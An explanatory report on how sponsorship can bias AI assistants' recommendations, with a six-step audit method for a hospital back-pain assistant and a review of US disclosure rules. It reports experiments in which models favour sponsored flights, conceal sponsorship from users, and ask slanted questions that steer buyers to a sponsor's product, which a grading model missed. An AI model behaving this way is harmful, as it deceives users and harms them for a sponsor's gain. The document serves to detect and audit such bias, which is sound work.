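The last request, which asked for a table and told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, nearly eliminated the sponsor's advantage. The same rule without a table worked almost as well in the open models, and nobody tested the table without the rule, so the title *Just Ask for a Table* overstates the evidence for the table. The safest conclusion is that sponsorship can do little to influence a choice once the user has said exactly how to make it.

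This is harder to do in medicine. "The cheapest acceptable drug" is a sensible rule only when the drugs work equally well, and a patient may not know which side effects to ask about. Jeannot, a doctor, suggests that colleagues ask the assistant for the alternatives and why it prefers one of them, and be suspicious if it gives no clinical reason. That is good advice, but a model given an advertisement can take clinical reasons from it.

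A neutral table also can't restore options that the assistant never received. The model in the experiment was given both flights, but if an assistant searches only a sponsor's catalogue, its table will list only the sponsor's products.

Maier and colleagues expect public education and comparison websites to limit the damage from sponsored advice. They cite air travel, where sites such as Skyscanner and Kayak made prices easier to compare. But education helps only users who learn what to ask the assistant, and the research on defaults gives little reason to expect that most will ask. They accept that neither remedy would do much for someone who needs a loan today, and they rely on the model's safety training for such cases.

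### Steering through questions

A sponsor can gain even if the part of the system that makes the recommendation has no information about the sponsor. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) split a shopping assistant into two parts. One asked the user a single question, and the other used the answer to recommend a product. Only the first part could be given the sponsor's identity.

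In one example, two pairs of headphones have scores out of ten:

| | Price | First feature | Comfort | Battery life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones A | $103 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Headphones B | $114 | 4 | 10 | 6 |

Suppose that B's maker is the sponsor. The assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" The buyer cares most about the first feature, then comfort, then battery life, and truthfully answers "comfort". The second part of the system recommends B because it is far more comfortable. Li gave this buyer's priorities weights of 68%, 22% and 10% and subtracted a little for a higher price, which makes A worth 0.760 to the buyer and B only 0.525. The recommendation fits the buyer's answer, but the buyer still ends up with the worse headphones because the assistant never asked about the first feature.

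Li ran 40 such cases with simulated buyers and three versions of the questioner. The neutral version asked about a useful trade-off, and the system chose the sponsor's product in 40% of cases. The second version was told that the platform would profit from one product but to stay helpful, and the results did not change. The third was explicitly told to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's, and the sponsor's share rose to 70%. The buyer was worse off in 12 of the 40 cases and better off in none.

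The middle result is reassuring because a mild incentive did not make this model ask slanted questions. The model, from OpenAI's GPT-6 series, was newer than those in the flight experiments. Li got a harmful result only by describing the tactic explicitly in the instructions. But an operator can do that too, and the system's recommendations would give an auditor no sign of it. Li had another model grade 20 of the slanted conversations. It judged all 20 recommendations consistent with what the buyer had said, although five of them left the buyer meaningfully worse off. It also judged that the question had failed to cover the main trade-off in all 20 conversations. An auditor should therefore read the assistant's questions as closely as its recommendations.

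Practice Fusion's pain alert did something similar with fixed software, by repeatedly prompting doctors for a pain score. A back-pain assistant could do it with a single question. If it asks, "Do you need relief today, or can you wait until tomorrow?", most people in pain will say today, and a fast-acting drug will look like the natural choice. The question gives people no chance to say they would prefer to avoid drugs altogether.

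Li's buyers were simulated, and all the products followed one simple pattern, so the 30-point rise is not an estimate for real shoppers. Li also summarises two experiments by Salvi and colleagues on sponsored conversation more generally, in which 2,012 real people chose e-books. They picked sponsored books substantially more often when a chatbot actively promoted the books than when they appeared as sponsored search results. The researchers also tested whether people would rather keep their book or take a dollar, and found no significant sign that those who had talked to the chatbot valued their books less. A disappointing e-book does its reader little harm, though, so the result may not carry over to a choice between drugs.

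## How to test a system for menu bias

An auditor can detect a sponsor's influence by running many cases and changing one thing at a time, even when no single answer reveals it. This audit has six steps. As an example, a hypothetical hospital applies them to an assistant that suggests treatments for chronic low back pain. The seller of a prescription pain-relief gel pays part of the assistant's costs.

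### Step 1: Build a reference set

A reference set is a list of acceptable options drawn up independently of the system. The hospital's auditors start from two guidelines whose panels had no ties to the gel's seller, then ask a physiotherapist, a psychologist and a family doctor from elsewhere what is missing. They end up with eight options: advice to stay active, exercise therapy, talking therapy, massage, spinal manipulation, an anti-inflammatory tablet, the gel, and no further treatment for now. The auditors fix the list before they run any cases, so nobody can drop an option after learning that the assistant never offers it.

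Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a far more detailed set from 100 real requests for specialist advice. (This is a different Wu from the one who tested sponsored flights.) Their 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions by how far the benefits outweighed the harms, with three ratings per action. Ratings allow for several good options in one case and show how serious each omission is. When the researchers tested AI systems against the set, omissions made up more than 80% of the potentially severe errors. An auditor who checked only whether each suggestion was sound would have missed all of these omissions.

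Measuring how often the system agrees with a guideline cannot replace a test for menu bias. A system can agree every time and still favour the sponsor, and omitting the same options as the guideline doesn't lower its score. A reference set has the same weakness if the people who compile it share the menu setter's conflicts of interest.

Even authors without conflicts of interest can share a blind spot. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) warns that standards of acceptable treatment come from the care system whose inequalities an auditor may be looking for. Software that undertreats everyone equally could therefore pass the audit. Checking against guidelines from another country, or patients' own accounts of what helped them, makes this less likely.

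### Step 2: Measure coverage

Coverage is the share of the reference set that the system ever offers. The auditors write 400 case descriptions that vary in age, severity and earlier treatment, and run them through the assistant as the hospital has set it up. Five of the eight options appear at least once:

coverage = 5 ÷ 8 = 62.5%

Talking therapy, massage and "no further treatment for now" never appear. Beside each missing option, the auditors write down who would benefit from its absence, as a lead to follow up rather than proof of bias. The gel's seller could gain from all three gaps, because patients who don't hear about those options are more likely to end up with a drug. The hospital's psychology department has a long waiting list, so it also benefits when nobody suggests talking therapy.

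Whether an option "never" appears depends partly on how many answers the auditors collect. If the assistant names an option in 1% of its answers, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 answers will include it, but less than a 2% chance that none of 400 will. The auditors should therefore report the number of answers along with the coverage.

They should also report how often each option appears, because an option that appears in only two of 400 answers still counts fully towards coverage. Coverage also weights every option equally, so it can't replace an estimate of the menu loss.

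### The Curbside Chatbots audit

*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, November 2026) reports a real audit of this kind on a much larger scale. The researchers wrote 19 mental-health cases in three versions, as if a clinician, a family member or the patient were asking. Each version came with five questions. One was open ("What would you recommend for this patient?"), and the other four asked about medications, therapies, procedures or apps. The researchers put every combination to 41 language models three times and collected 35,055 answers.

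They also had 29 of the models rate the options on four prepared lists, from −3 for a clearly wrong choice to +3 for an excellent first choice. The lists covered 343 options, including "no medication" and discredited treatments such as lobotomy. They shuffled each list every time they used it. They didn't define any right answers, because experts often disagree about mental-health treatment, so the audit doesn't establish which options the models should offer.

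The models mostly recommended what they rated well. When each condition is analyzed separately, there are 621 cases in which an option appeared in at least 5% of the relevant answers. The option's average rating was above zero in 537 of them.

The models' recommendations depended heavily on who was asking and how. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug with US approval for binge-eating disorder. When asked about medications, the models recommended it in 91% of answers to clinicians and 79% of answers to patients. When asked an open question, they recommended it in 92% of answers to clinicians but only 18% of answers to patients. An auditor who wrote every case in a clinician's style would wrongly conclude that almost everyone hears about this drug. Part of the gap may be because the clinician's version named the diagnosis, while the patient's version only described the symptoms.

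A narrow question can also add options. One case described someone under ordinary stress who probably needed no treatment. The models recommended the meditation app Headspace in 6.5% of answers to the open question and in 84% of answers to the question about apps. Auditors should therefore include open questions and word their questions as the system's users would.

Patients also saw more brand names. Among answers that named the antidepressant sertraline, 35% of those to patients used the brand name Zoloft, compared with 17% of those to clinicians. Marketing could explain this, or the models may be using the names that patients know. The study's design can't distinguish between these explanations.

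Only 40.2% of the treatments and resources the models named matched an option on the lists. Most of the rest were things the lists weren't meant to cover, such as drug classes and support organisations, but some were treatments the researchers had missed and will add to the next version. The hospital's auditors should also go through their own unmatched answers, since some may be treatments missing from their list.

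### Step 3: Run paired tests

A sponsor can gain even when every option is on the menu. A paired test can detect this by running the same case twice, changing one thing, and comparing the answers. The most direct version adds or removes the sponsor's message, either an advertisement or an instruction in the system prompt.

Another version swaps a drug's brand name for its generic name. *TxAgent* (2025), a paper on an AI system for choosing treatments, does this throughout a set of drug questions. Another set replaces the name with a description of the drug. Changed answers in that set are harder to interpret because the models often failed to recognise the drug. TxAgent identified it 60.1% of the time and GPT-4o 55.8%.

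Auditors should test several brands, since a model may respond oddly to one particular name. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, used several patient names for the same reason. They also gave both halves of each pair the same seed, a number that controls a model's random choices, so that fewer answers would differ by chance.

The auditors can also move the gel from the top of the list to the bottom. If the assistant picks it much more often when it is at the top, whoever controls the order can influence the advice without paying for a message.

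Finally, testers can add "none of these" to a closed list. If the assistant often chooses it, the original list was forcing it to make a recommendation in cases where it would otherwise have made none. More "none" answers don't necessarily mean better advice, because doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of the NOHARM cases.

### McNemar's statistic

The hospital's auditors run all 400 cases with and without the seller's message. The assistant recommends the gel in 140 cases without it and 190 with it, a rise of 12.5 percentage points. The pairs divide like this:

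| | Gel chosen with message | Gel not chosen with message | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gel chosen without message | 120 | 20 | 140 |
| Gel not chosen without message | 70 | 190 | 260 |
| Total | 190 | 210 | 400 |

In 310 cases the choice stayed the same, and McNemar's test ignores these. The other 90 are switches, 70 towards the gel and 20 away from it. If the message had no effect, a switch would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and the auditors would expect about 45 in each direction. The statistic measures how far the result is from an even split:

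McNemar's statistic = (70 − 20)² ÷ (70 + 20) = 2,500 ÷ 90 = 27.8

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value as high as 27.8 less than once in a million tests, so the auditors can be confident that the message changed the assistant's choices.

The version of the test matters when there are few switches. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend the exact version, but Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found it too cautious. On data from 21 children, the exact version gave a 7.0% probability of such a lopsided result by chance, while a corrected version called mid-p gave 3.9%. Fagerland and colleagues recommend mid-p, which anyone can calculate in Excel. With 90 switches, every version leads to the same conclusion.

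The statistic doesn't measure the size of the effect. If the auditors had run 40,000 cases and found 4,750 switches towards the gel and 4,250 away, the statistic would still be 27.8, but the rise would be only 1.25 points. They should therefore report the rise with its confidence interval, which in the 400 cases runs from about 8 to 17 points.

A high value also doesn't show that the gel was a worse choice for the patients who switched, or that any doctor would follow the advice. Bias can be present even when the value is low, because opposite effects can cancel out. For example, the message might make the assistant favor the gel for younger patients and avoid it for older ones.

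The test also assumes that the pairs are independent. Suppose the auditors had written only 40 cases and run each pair ten times. Seven cases might then account for all 70 switches towards the gel, and two cases for all 20 switches away from it. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* uses an adjusted version of the test that treats each case, with its repeated answers, as one unit. Here it would give (7 − 2)² ÷ 9 = 2.8, which is within the range of chance. Auditors therefore learn more from adding new cases than from repeating old ones.

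### Answers that change by themselves

A language model may give different answers to the same prompt. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 16 invented patients through a clinical assistant ten times each, with identical wording. The assistant's decision differed in 8.7% of the pairs of runs they compared. The rate was 2.2% for decisions about moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for whether to urge caution about controlled drugs. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

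The hospital's auditors therefore can't blame the sponsor for all 90 switches. At a rate of 8.7%, about 35 of the 400 pairs would switch even if the message didn't change. They should measure this background rate for their own system by repeating some cases with the message and some without it.

It would also be a mistake to conclude that a system is fair because its answers change no more often than usual. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why with a formula for yes-or-no choices:

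expected share of pairs that differ = background rate + (change in the chance of a yes)²

The background rate here is the average for the two conditions. If the message raises the chance of recommending the gel by 12.5 points in every case, it adds only 0.125², or about 1.6 points, to the share of pairs that differ. A background rate of 20.9% would rise to 22.5%, which matches the auditors' 90 switches in 400. Someone who only counted switches would see almost no effect, although the sponsor had gained 50 recommendations. McNemar's test detects the effect because it takes the direction of the switches into account.

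Running many tests also produces false alarms. If the auditors run four kinds of paired test on each of eight options, they should expect one or two of the 32 results to be significant at the 5% level by chance. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons between patients in their larger study, and none was still significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

### Measurement errors that hide bias

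When a system answers in free text, auditors often use another language model, called a judge, to classify the answers. Maier and colleagues made three mistakes at this stage when they first tried to repeat the sponsored-flight experiments. Each changed a result by tens of percentage points without producing an error message.

Each judge's reply was at first limited to 64 tokens, or word fragments. Some judges used all 64 on hidden reasoning and never gave a verdict, so the software recorded "unclear". As a result, sponsored recommendations appeared to make up 4.7% of the total, whereas the original experiment implied about 65%. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens fixed the problem.

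Several models put their answer in a field meant for reasoning and left the normal answer field empty. The software saved a blank and never graded it, so these models seemed to mention sponsored flights less often than they actually did.

The judge also read the models' private reasoning, which repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt. It counted this as disclosure, although the user would never see it. Models appeared to hide the sponsorship only 3% of the time, compared with about 96% in the result the team was trying to reproduce. The team fixed this by removing the reasoning before grading.

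All three mistakes made the models look less biased than they were, so an auditor hoping for a clean result would have had little reason to look for them. The best protection is to save every answer in full, count the blanks and "unclear" grades, and read a random sample by hand. It also helps to give the judge some answers whose correct grade is already known.

Auditors should decide beforehand how to treat failed answers, so that they can't choose the rule that gives the result they want. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026), an audit of how models choose between physicians, retried failed answers up to twice and excluded a model from a test if more than 5% of its answers still failed.

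The choice of judge matters even when the software works. Maier and colleagues had three judges grade the same 1,000 replies from the flight experiment, and the share of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the judge. That 24-point spread is nearly twice the 12.5-point rise in the invented audit. Comparisons are safer than single figures if the same judge grades both halves of each pair, because some of its errors then cancel. For example, when users asked for a comparison table, all three judges put the share below 2%.

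Flathers and colleagues compared their judge with two human coders, who both read the same 200 answers and marked which treatments the model had advised against. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the coders scored 0.84 with each other and the judge scored 0.83 with them. On whether an answer told the user to see a professional, the scores were only 0.39 and 0.44. An auditor should repeat this check for each question the judge has to answer.

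### Step 4: Check who gets the advice

Prepared cases can't test the trigger. For that, the auditors compare the patients who should have received advice with those who did.

Auditors can test a system before launch. Seymour, Leas and colleagues (2016), in *Prescription reporting with immediate medication utilization mapping (PRIMUM)*, ran the rule for an opioid-safety alert "silently", so the software recorded when the alert would have appeared but clinicians didn't see it. The researchers used the data to change the rule's thresholds. The alert would have appeared in 21.75% of prescribing encounters and 1.3% of all encounters. A silent run also gives auditors a record of prescribing before the system can influence it.

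In the invented hospital, 1,000 patients meet the guideline's criteria for advice on back pain. The assistant opens for 600 of them and for 200 patients who don't meet the criteria. So it misses 40% of the patients it should reach, and 25% of its openings are unnecessary.

The auditors then group the 1,000 patients by anything that could matter to the sponsor. Suppose only private insurance covers the gel, and half of the patients are privately insured. If the assistant opens for 75% of the privately insured and 45% of the others, it reaches the seller's likely customers much more often. There may be an innocent reason, such as more complete records for insured patients, so the auditors next read the trigger rule and the minutes of the meeting that approved it.

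### Step 5: Compare real decisions

The paired tests measure what the assistant recommends. The auditors need prescription and referral records from before and after its launch to find out whether the assistant changes treatment.

Researchers often use such comparisons to study opioid prescribing. Slovis, Riggio and colleagues (2021), in *Reduction in Hospital System Opioid Prescribing for Acute Pain*, analysed a 24-month period around a change in one hospital system's presets. Duan, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Opioid and Naloxone Prescribing Following Insertion of Prompts*, followed 6,515 clinicians and found that opioid prescribing fell after electronic prompts appeared. But the prompts were meant to help clinicians comply with a California law, so the law itself may explain part of the fall.

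A comparison group deals with much of this problem. Suppose gel prescriptions rise from 10 to 16 per 100 back-pain patients at clinics with the assistant, and from 10 to 13 at clinics without it. The best estimate of the assistant's effect is then three extra prescriptions per 100 patients, not six. Choosing at random which clinics get the assistant first is better still.

Auditors should look at each option and each site separately. *Experiences and Outcomes of Using e-Prescribing for Opioids*, a review, describes a study by Ancker and colleagues of alerts that encouraged doctors to follow opioid guidelines. The total number of opioid prescriptions didn't change, but the share that followed the guidelines rose from 12% to 31% at one practice. A health centre saw no such increase. An auditor who counted only total prescriptions would have missed the improvement, and one who averaged the two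 sites would have missed the difference between them.

### Step 6: Repeat the audit after every update

An audit describes a system on the day of the test. Companies can update a model without changing its name, as Bellibatlu and colleagues warn. Maier and colleagues may have seen this with GPT-4o. It recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of their trials, while the original results implied about 71%. They think the most likely explanation is that the name now refers to a later version.

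Asking the vendor for a fixed version helps, but one isn't always available. Only five of the 41 models in the Curbside Chatbots audit came in a dated version researchers could select. Flathers and colleagues also cite a November 2026 study by Roy Perlis, which showed that a model's advice on depression can shift even when the model and its prompt stay the same. The auditors should therefore also repeat their tests when the assistant gets new sources or tools, when a guideline changes, and when the hospital or vendor signs a new sponsor.

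Between full audits, the hospital could run 50 of its 400 cases every month. That would be too few to detect a small shift, but enough to notice if an option disappeared or the gel suddenly became the usual answer. The auditors should keep some cases secret so nobody can tune the assistant to pass.

### What access an auditor needs

| Part of the audit | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Coverage | The assistant as the hospital runs it, with the same system prompt, sources and tools, and permission to run hundreds of cases |
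| Paired tests | A way to turn the sponsor's message on and off, and control over the order of options |
| Grading | The full text of every answer |
| Trigger | The rule, the log of when it fired, and records of all patients who might qualify |
| Real decisions | Prescriptions and referrals from sites with and without the system |
| Updates | Version numbers, and notice of changes to the model, prompt, sources or sponsors |

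A hospital already holds the patient records and can ask in its contract for whatever else the tests require. A regulator may be able to demand it. An outside researcher with an ordinary account can measure coverage and swap brand names, but usually can't remove a sponsor's message from the system prompt.

Testing the underlying model is a poor substitute for testing the product. Flathers and colleagues sent their questions directly to the models with no system prompt. They note that the public chatbots, which add their own instructions and often a web search, may answer differently. The NOHARM team typed some of its cases into the products by hand. Wherever the team could compare these results with its automated tests, the products did worse, although the two sets of tests took place at different times.

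Test results also depend on the system's settings. Young and Matthews tested 24 combinations of model and settings, and the share of responses that gave the same patient the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across them. A vendor's test report on another configuration is therefore weak evidence about the one a hospital has installed.

The vendor might also give auditors a special account that carries no sponsorship. To detect this, the hospital's auditors can enter some cases through an ordinary doctor's login and check that the gel appears about as often as it did in the main test.

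## What disclosure of the menu's authors and funders achieves

An audit like this needs hundreds of cases and the vendor's cooperation. Disclosure takes much less work, because the vendor or hospital only has to write down who set the menu and who paid for it. But disclosure protects people only if somebody reads it and can act on it.

### What a useful disclosure contains

At the invented hospital with the back-pain tool, the software vendor earns $40 for every patient it refers to an online spine clinic. An honest notice for that tool could look like this (the date is invented too):

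| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who chose the options? | A spine surgeons' society wrote the guideline. The hospital's pharmacy committee, risk manager and physiotherapy manager changed the list. The vendor set the order. |
| Who pays, and what do they gain? | The hospital pays the vendor for the software. The online spine clinic pays the vendor $40 per referral and gains the patients. |
| What is missing, and why? | Talking therapy, because the guideline omits it. The exercise class, because its waiting list was too long. |
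| When did the menu last change? | 3 March 2026, when the physiotherapy manager removed the exercise class. |

A buyer who reads "$40 per referral" in a disclosure knows which option to test first. A vaguer disclosure, such as "We may receive industry support," would be just as true but wouldn't help the buyer decide what to test.

Listing what is missing takes the most judgement, because nobody can name every treatment that a tool omits. The hospital could list the options that a committee considered and rejected, and any in an auditor's reference set that the tool never offers. Disclosing omissions can help even when nobody has a financial stake. In the hypothetical sepsis case, a note that the order set covers only routine needs would have warned the doctor not to infer anything from the absence of kidney drainage.

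### Source attributes and HTI-1

ONC runs the US certification programme for health-records software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. In 2021, 96% of hospitals had certified software, according to ONC's proposal in the Federal Register (2025).

Source attributes are facts about a decision-support tool that certified software must make available. Under rules dating from 2012, they applied to "evidence-based" tools, such as an alert that follows a published guideline. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists four: the research or guideline behind the tool, its developer, its funding source, and its release and revision dates.

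The funding requirement therefore already existed when Practice Fusion launched its pain alert in 2016, but it didn't reveal the opioid maker's payment. A tester can check that software has a place to name the funder, but can't easily check that the entry is true. SLI Compliance's *ONC New* reports that ONC later asked the bodies that certify software to give specific attention to how vendors made source attributes available to users.

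In January 2024, ONC finalised a broader rule called HTI-1. Vendors had until the end of that year to also disclose whether an evidence-based tool used data on patients' demographics, social circumstances or health status. For predictive tools, such as a sepsis risk score, the rule required vendors to disclose 31 attributes, which the industry calls a "model card". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the rules, says these attributes included who built and paid for the tool, what data it learned from, how well it performed and how the vendor would monitor it. Vendors also had to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

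Even at its fullest, this list left gaps that matter for option menus. It had no entry for options considered and rejected. The funding attribute covered money for a tool's development, so a vendor could argue that a $40 commission on later referrals didn't count. Vendors had to supply the information only for their own tools. If a hospital connected another company's free assistant to its records, that company might not have to disclose anything under HTI-1.

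### Why ONC removed the model cards

In December 2025, ONC proposed to remove all source attributes for both evidence-based and predictive tools. It said most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use them, and that it had no public evidence of "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" having opened one. It had expected that better choices of sepsis software would save up to $3 billion over ten years, but saw no sign of this. Vendors also complained about the cost, and about competitors who sold similar AI tools without having to follow the same rules.

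ONC finalised the new rule, HTI-5, in October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule is meant to save $1.55 billion. That estimate covers the whole rule, which also drops 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, so it doesn't show what the model cards cost.

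A large majority of commenters opposed the change. Some replied that the main readers of the disclosures had always been hospitals' governance, procurement and safety teams, not bedside clinicians. ONC accepted that transparency has value but still removed the requirement.

The commenters have the better argument about who the readers were. ONC's own guidance on HTI-1 (2024) let hospitals give only selected users access to source attributes. Low use at the bedside would be expected in a hospital that did so, and it doesn't show that the information was useless to a purchasing committee.

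ONC's evidence of low use was also thin. It cited an April 2025 letter from the EHR Association, written less than four months after the deadline for providing the new attributes. The association is a trade group for records vendors, which save money if the requirement is removed, and it said it was pleased that the final rule adopted a number of its recommendations (EHR Association, 2026). ONC cited no vendor counts for the use of source attributes, though it had them for another feature, including 66 million medications that users of Epic's software had checked against outside records.

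But the commenters' argument doesn't show that the model cards did any good. ONC also said it knew of no public evidence that the cards had led anyone to remove a deficient algorithm or test one on local patients. A year is a short time to produce such evidence, though, and a committee that rejects a product has little reason to publish its decision.

### When the change takes effect and what survives

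GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a letter to Congress about HTI-5, gives 28 December 2026 as the effective date of HTI-5 and 1 January 2027 as the date for three of its amendments. Nonalgorithmic gives the December date for the end of the model cards. A hospital should save copies of the cards it has before then, because they record what each vendor stated about its product.

It is less clear whether vendors will still have to disclose the funding of tools that aren't predictive, such as order sets and simple alerts. The proposal would have ended this requirement too, but ONC removed 14 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed, so the final wording may differ. Pennic and Nonalgorithmic describe the end of model cards for AI and don't mention funding disclosure for other tools. The wording can be checked in paragraph (b)(11)(iv) of section 170.315 of the federal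 health-technology regulations, which held the list of source attributes. Whatever the regulations require, a buyer can ask for a contract term that makes the vendor disclose who funded an order set.

The proposal did keep a requirement that certified software let users record what they did with advice from an evidence-based tool. ONC's examples include accepting, ignoring, overriding or modifying the advice. These records could help an auditor see how users responded, but they don't show who paid for the advice.

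### European and state law

EU consumer law has a more relevant rule for sponsored options. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, as amended in 2019, traders that show consumers search results must clearly disclose any payment for a higher ranking. This could apply to a travel assistant that puts a sponsored flight first, if its answer counts as a search result. It doesn't cover software that a hospital buys for its doctors, because the directive protects consumers. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act requires instructions that identify the provider and describe the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, but not a list of funders or rejected options.

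California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires clinics to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their health, unless a licensed professional has reviewed it. A patient could read this notice and still not know that a drug company had paid for the advice.

### Experiments on disclosing a conflict

Even a truthful disclosure can make advice worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had people estimate the value of coins in jars that they saw briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had seen the jars up close suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. The researchers told some of the estimators about this second arrangement and kept it from others. Average figures, rounded to the nearest dollar, were:

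| Adviser's incentive | Adviser's suggestion | Listener's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimate | $16 | $14 |
| High estimate, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| High estimate, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Listeners became more sceptical after disclosure. Their estimates were about $6 below the advice, compared with $3 when they didn't know about the conflict. But advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, which was more than listeners' extra discount. Disclosure left advisers with more money and listeners with less. The researchers suggest that advisers exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, and felt freer to do so because listeners had been warned.

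These advisers were students playing a short game, so we can't infer much about medicine from the dollar amounts. The exaggeration was also a human reaction to disclosure. A software vendor might react the same way and push a sponsor's product harder once a notice is in place, but a fixed alert won't change because somebody adds a line about funding. The listeners' difficulty is more likely to arise in medicine too, because someone who learns that a conflict exists still doesn't know how far it has moved the advice, and so can't tell how much to discount it.

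People may also follow advice they no longer trust. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain had people choose between two lotteries, the worse of which benefited their adviser. When the adviser disclosed this, people trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to take it, partly because refusing would have looked like an accusation. The pressure was weaker when the disclosure came from someone else, or when people could choose in private or change their minds later.

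This pressure should be weak when software provides the disclosure, because a doctor alone with a screen has nobody to offend. It could return when the doctor tells the patient, "My clinic earns $40 if you go there." A letter from the hospital before the appointment would be safer than a remark during it, and giving the patient time to decide at home would also help.

Disclosure worked better when advisers could avoid the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers could accept or refuse an incentive that conflicted with the listener's interests. When they had to disclose the incentive, more of them refused it, and their advice was less biased as a result. *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure could also reduce bias when the setting reminded advisers that clients come first.

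The effect of disclosure therefore depends largely on whether the menu setter can give up the interest being disclosed. A vendor can turn down a sponsor, and is more likely to do so if every customer will see the sponsor's name. Disclosure won't remove a surgeon's belief in surgery or a hospital's need to control costs, which are harder to give up.

A label is no protection against the part of the system that reads it, either, as the language models in the drug-advertising experiment showed.

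### The Open Payments register

Open Payments, a register that Congress required in 2010, is the largest real-world test of disclosure in medicine. The government published the first data in 2014.

Disclosing industry payments to physicians has had little effect on the payments. Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2021), in *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians*, estimated that disclosure cut monthly payments by about 2% on average. Payments rose for some combinations of doctor and drug, possibly because a public list also shows companies what their rivals pay.

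Disclosure may change prescribing more than it changes payments. In *Let the Sunshine In* (2020), the same three researchers studied an earlier disclosure law in Massachusetts by comparing doctors in the state's border counties with doctors just across the border, who were not subject to the law. Prescriptions for all three types of drug they studied (statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics) fell in Massachusetts relative to the other side. Comparing neighbours makes it less likely that a national trend explains the result. But the drop may have left some patients without a drug they needed.

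Few patients seem to have noticed the disclosures. *Public Awareness of and Contact With Physicians Who Receive Industry Payments* (Pham-Kanter, Mello and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 3,542 US adults. Only 12% knew that the payment information was public, and 5% knew whether their own doctor had received payments. Among those whom the researchers could match to a particular doctor, 65% had seen one who took industry money in the previous year. If disclosure changed what doctors prescribed, it was probably because doctors knew that their names would be published.

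### What each reader can do with it

Clinicians react to a funder's name, but not only when the research is weak. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues gave 269 US internists summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and stated funder. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when the stated funder was a company as when it was the government, and doctors marked down strong industry trials as well as weak ones. A sponsor's name on an alert could likewise lead them to dismiss good advice, such as a vaccine reminder that a vaccine maker paid for. A list of missing options is more useful at the bedside, because the doctor can act on it immediately.

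Patients have fewer ways to act on a disclosure. *Patient Responses to Physician Disclosures of Industry Conflicts of Interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised experiment with 1,903 patients who had appointments at the Cleveland Clinic. Some received a letter beforehand about their doctor's ties to companies. They knew more about those ties afterwards, but the letter had no significant effect on their trust in the doctor or on whether they kept the appointment. That might be reasonable, since a patient who has waited months for a specialist may have nowhere else to go. Disclosure is more useful to a patient who can easily get a second opinion, or to someone choosing between two flights.

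**Purchasers** can act before anyone receives the advice. A hospital that reads about the $40 commission can ask the vendor to remove it, test the spine clinic's place on the list, or buy another product. It has more bargaining power than a doctor or patient because the vendor wants the sale. With the federal requirement ending for predictive tools, Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into the purchase contract and request them again at every model update. The contract should also require the vendor to disclose the missing options and any payment that depends on what the tool recommends, since the federal list didn't clearly cover either. Large hospitals can probably insist on this, but a small clinic that takes free software may have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

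**Investigators** can use a disclosure even if nobody else reads it. They can compare a dated statement that a tool has no sponsor with bank records and emails, and a false statement can help show that the vendor meant to deceive. Researchers have already checked guideline authors' declarations against the Open Payments register and found some who left payments out. But companies must report to the register only what they pay to clinicians and teaching hospitals, not to software vendors, so the opioid maker would not have had to list its payments to Practice Fusion.

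## How to decide the menu's width and who controls it

A hospital may learn from a disclosure that its vendor earns $40 per referral, but it still has to decide which options its tool should list and who should choose them. Listing every option is rarely best.

### The case for a narrow menu

Hospitals restricted doctors' options long before they had software to do it. A formulary is the list of drugs that a hospital's doctors can normally order. A committee of doctors, pharmacists and other staff compares drugs on safety, effectiveness and price, and decides which to include. If three anti-inflammatories work equally well, the committee may list only one so that the hospital can get a lower price by buying more of it. Staff then have fewer doses to remember. Doctors can usually request an unlisted drug for a patient who needs it.

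A short menu also takes less attention and can cut waste. Urine cultures fell by nearly half in the emergency department that kept only one urine test in its order set.

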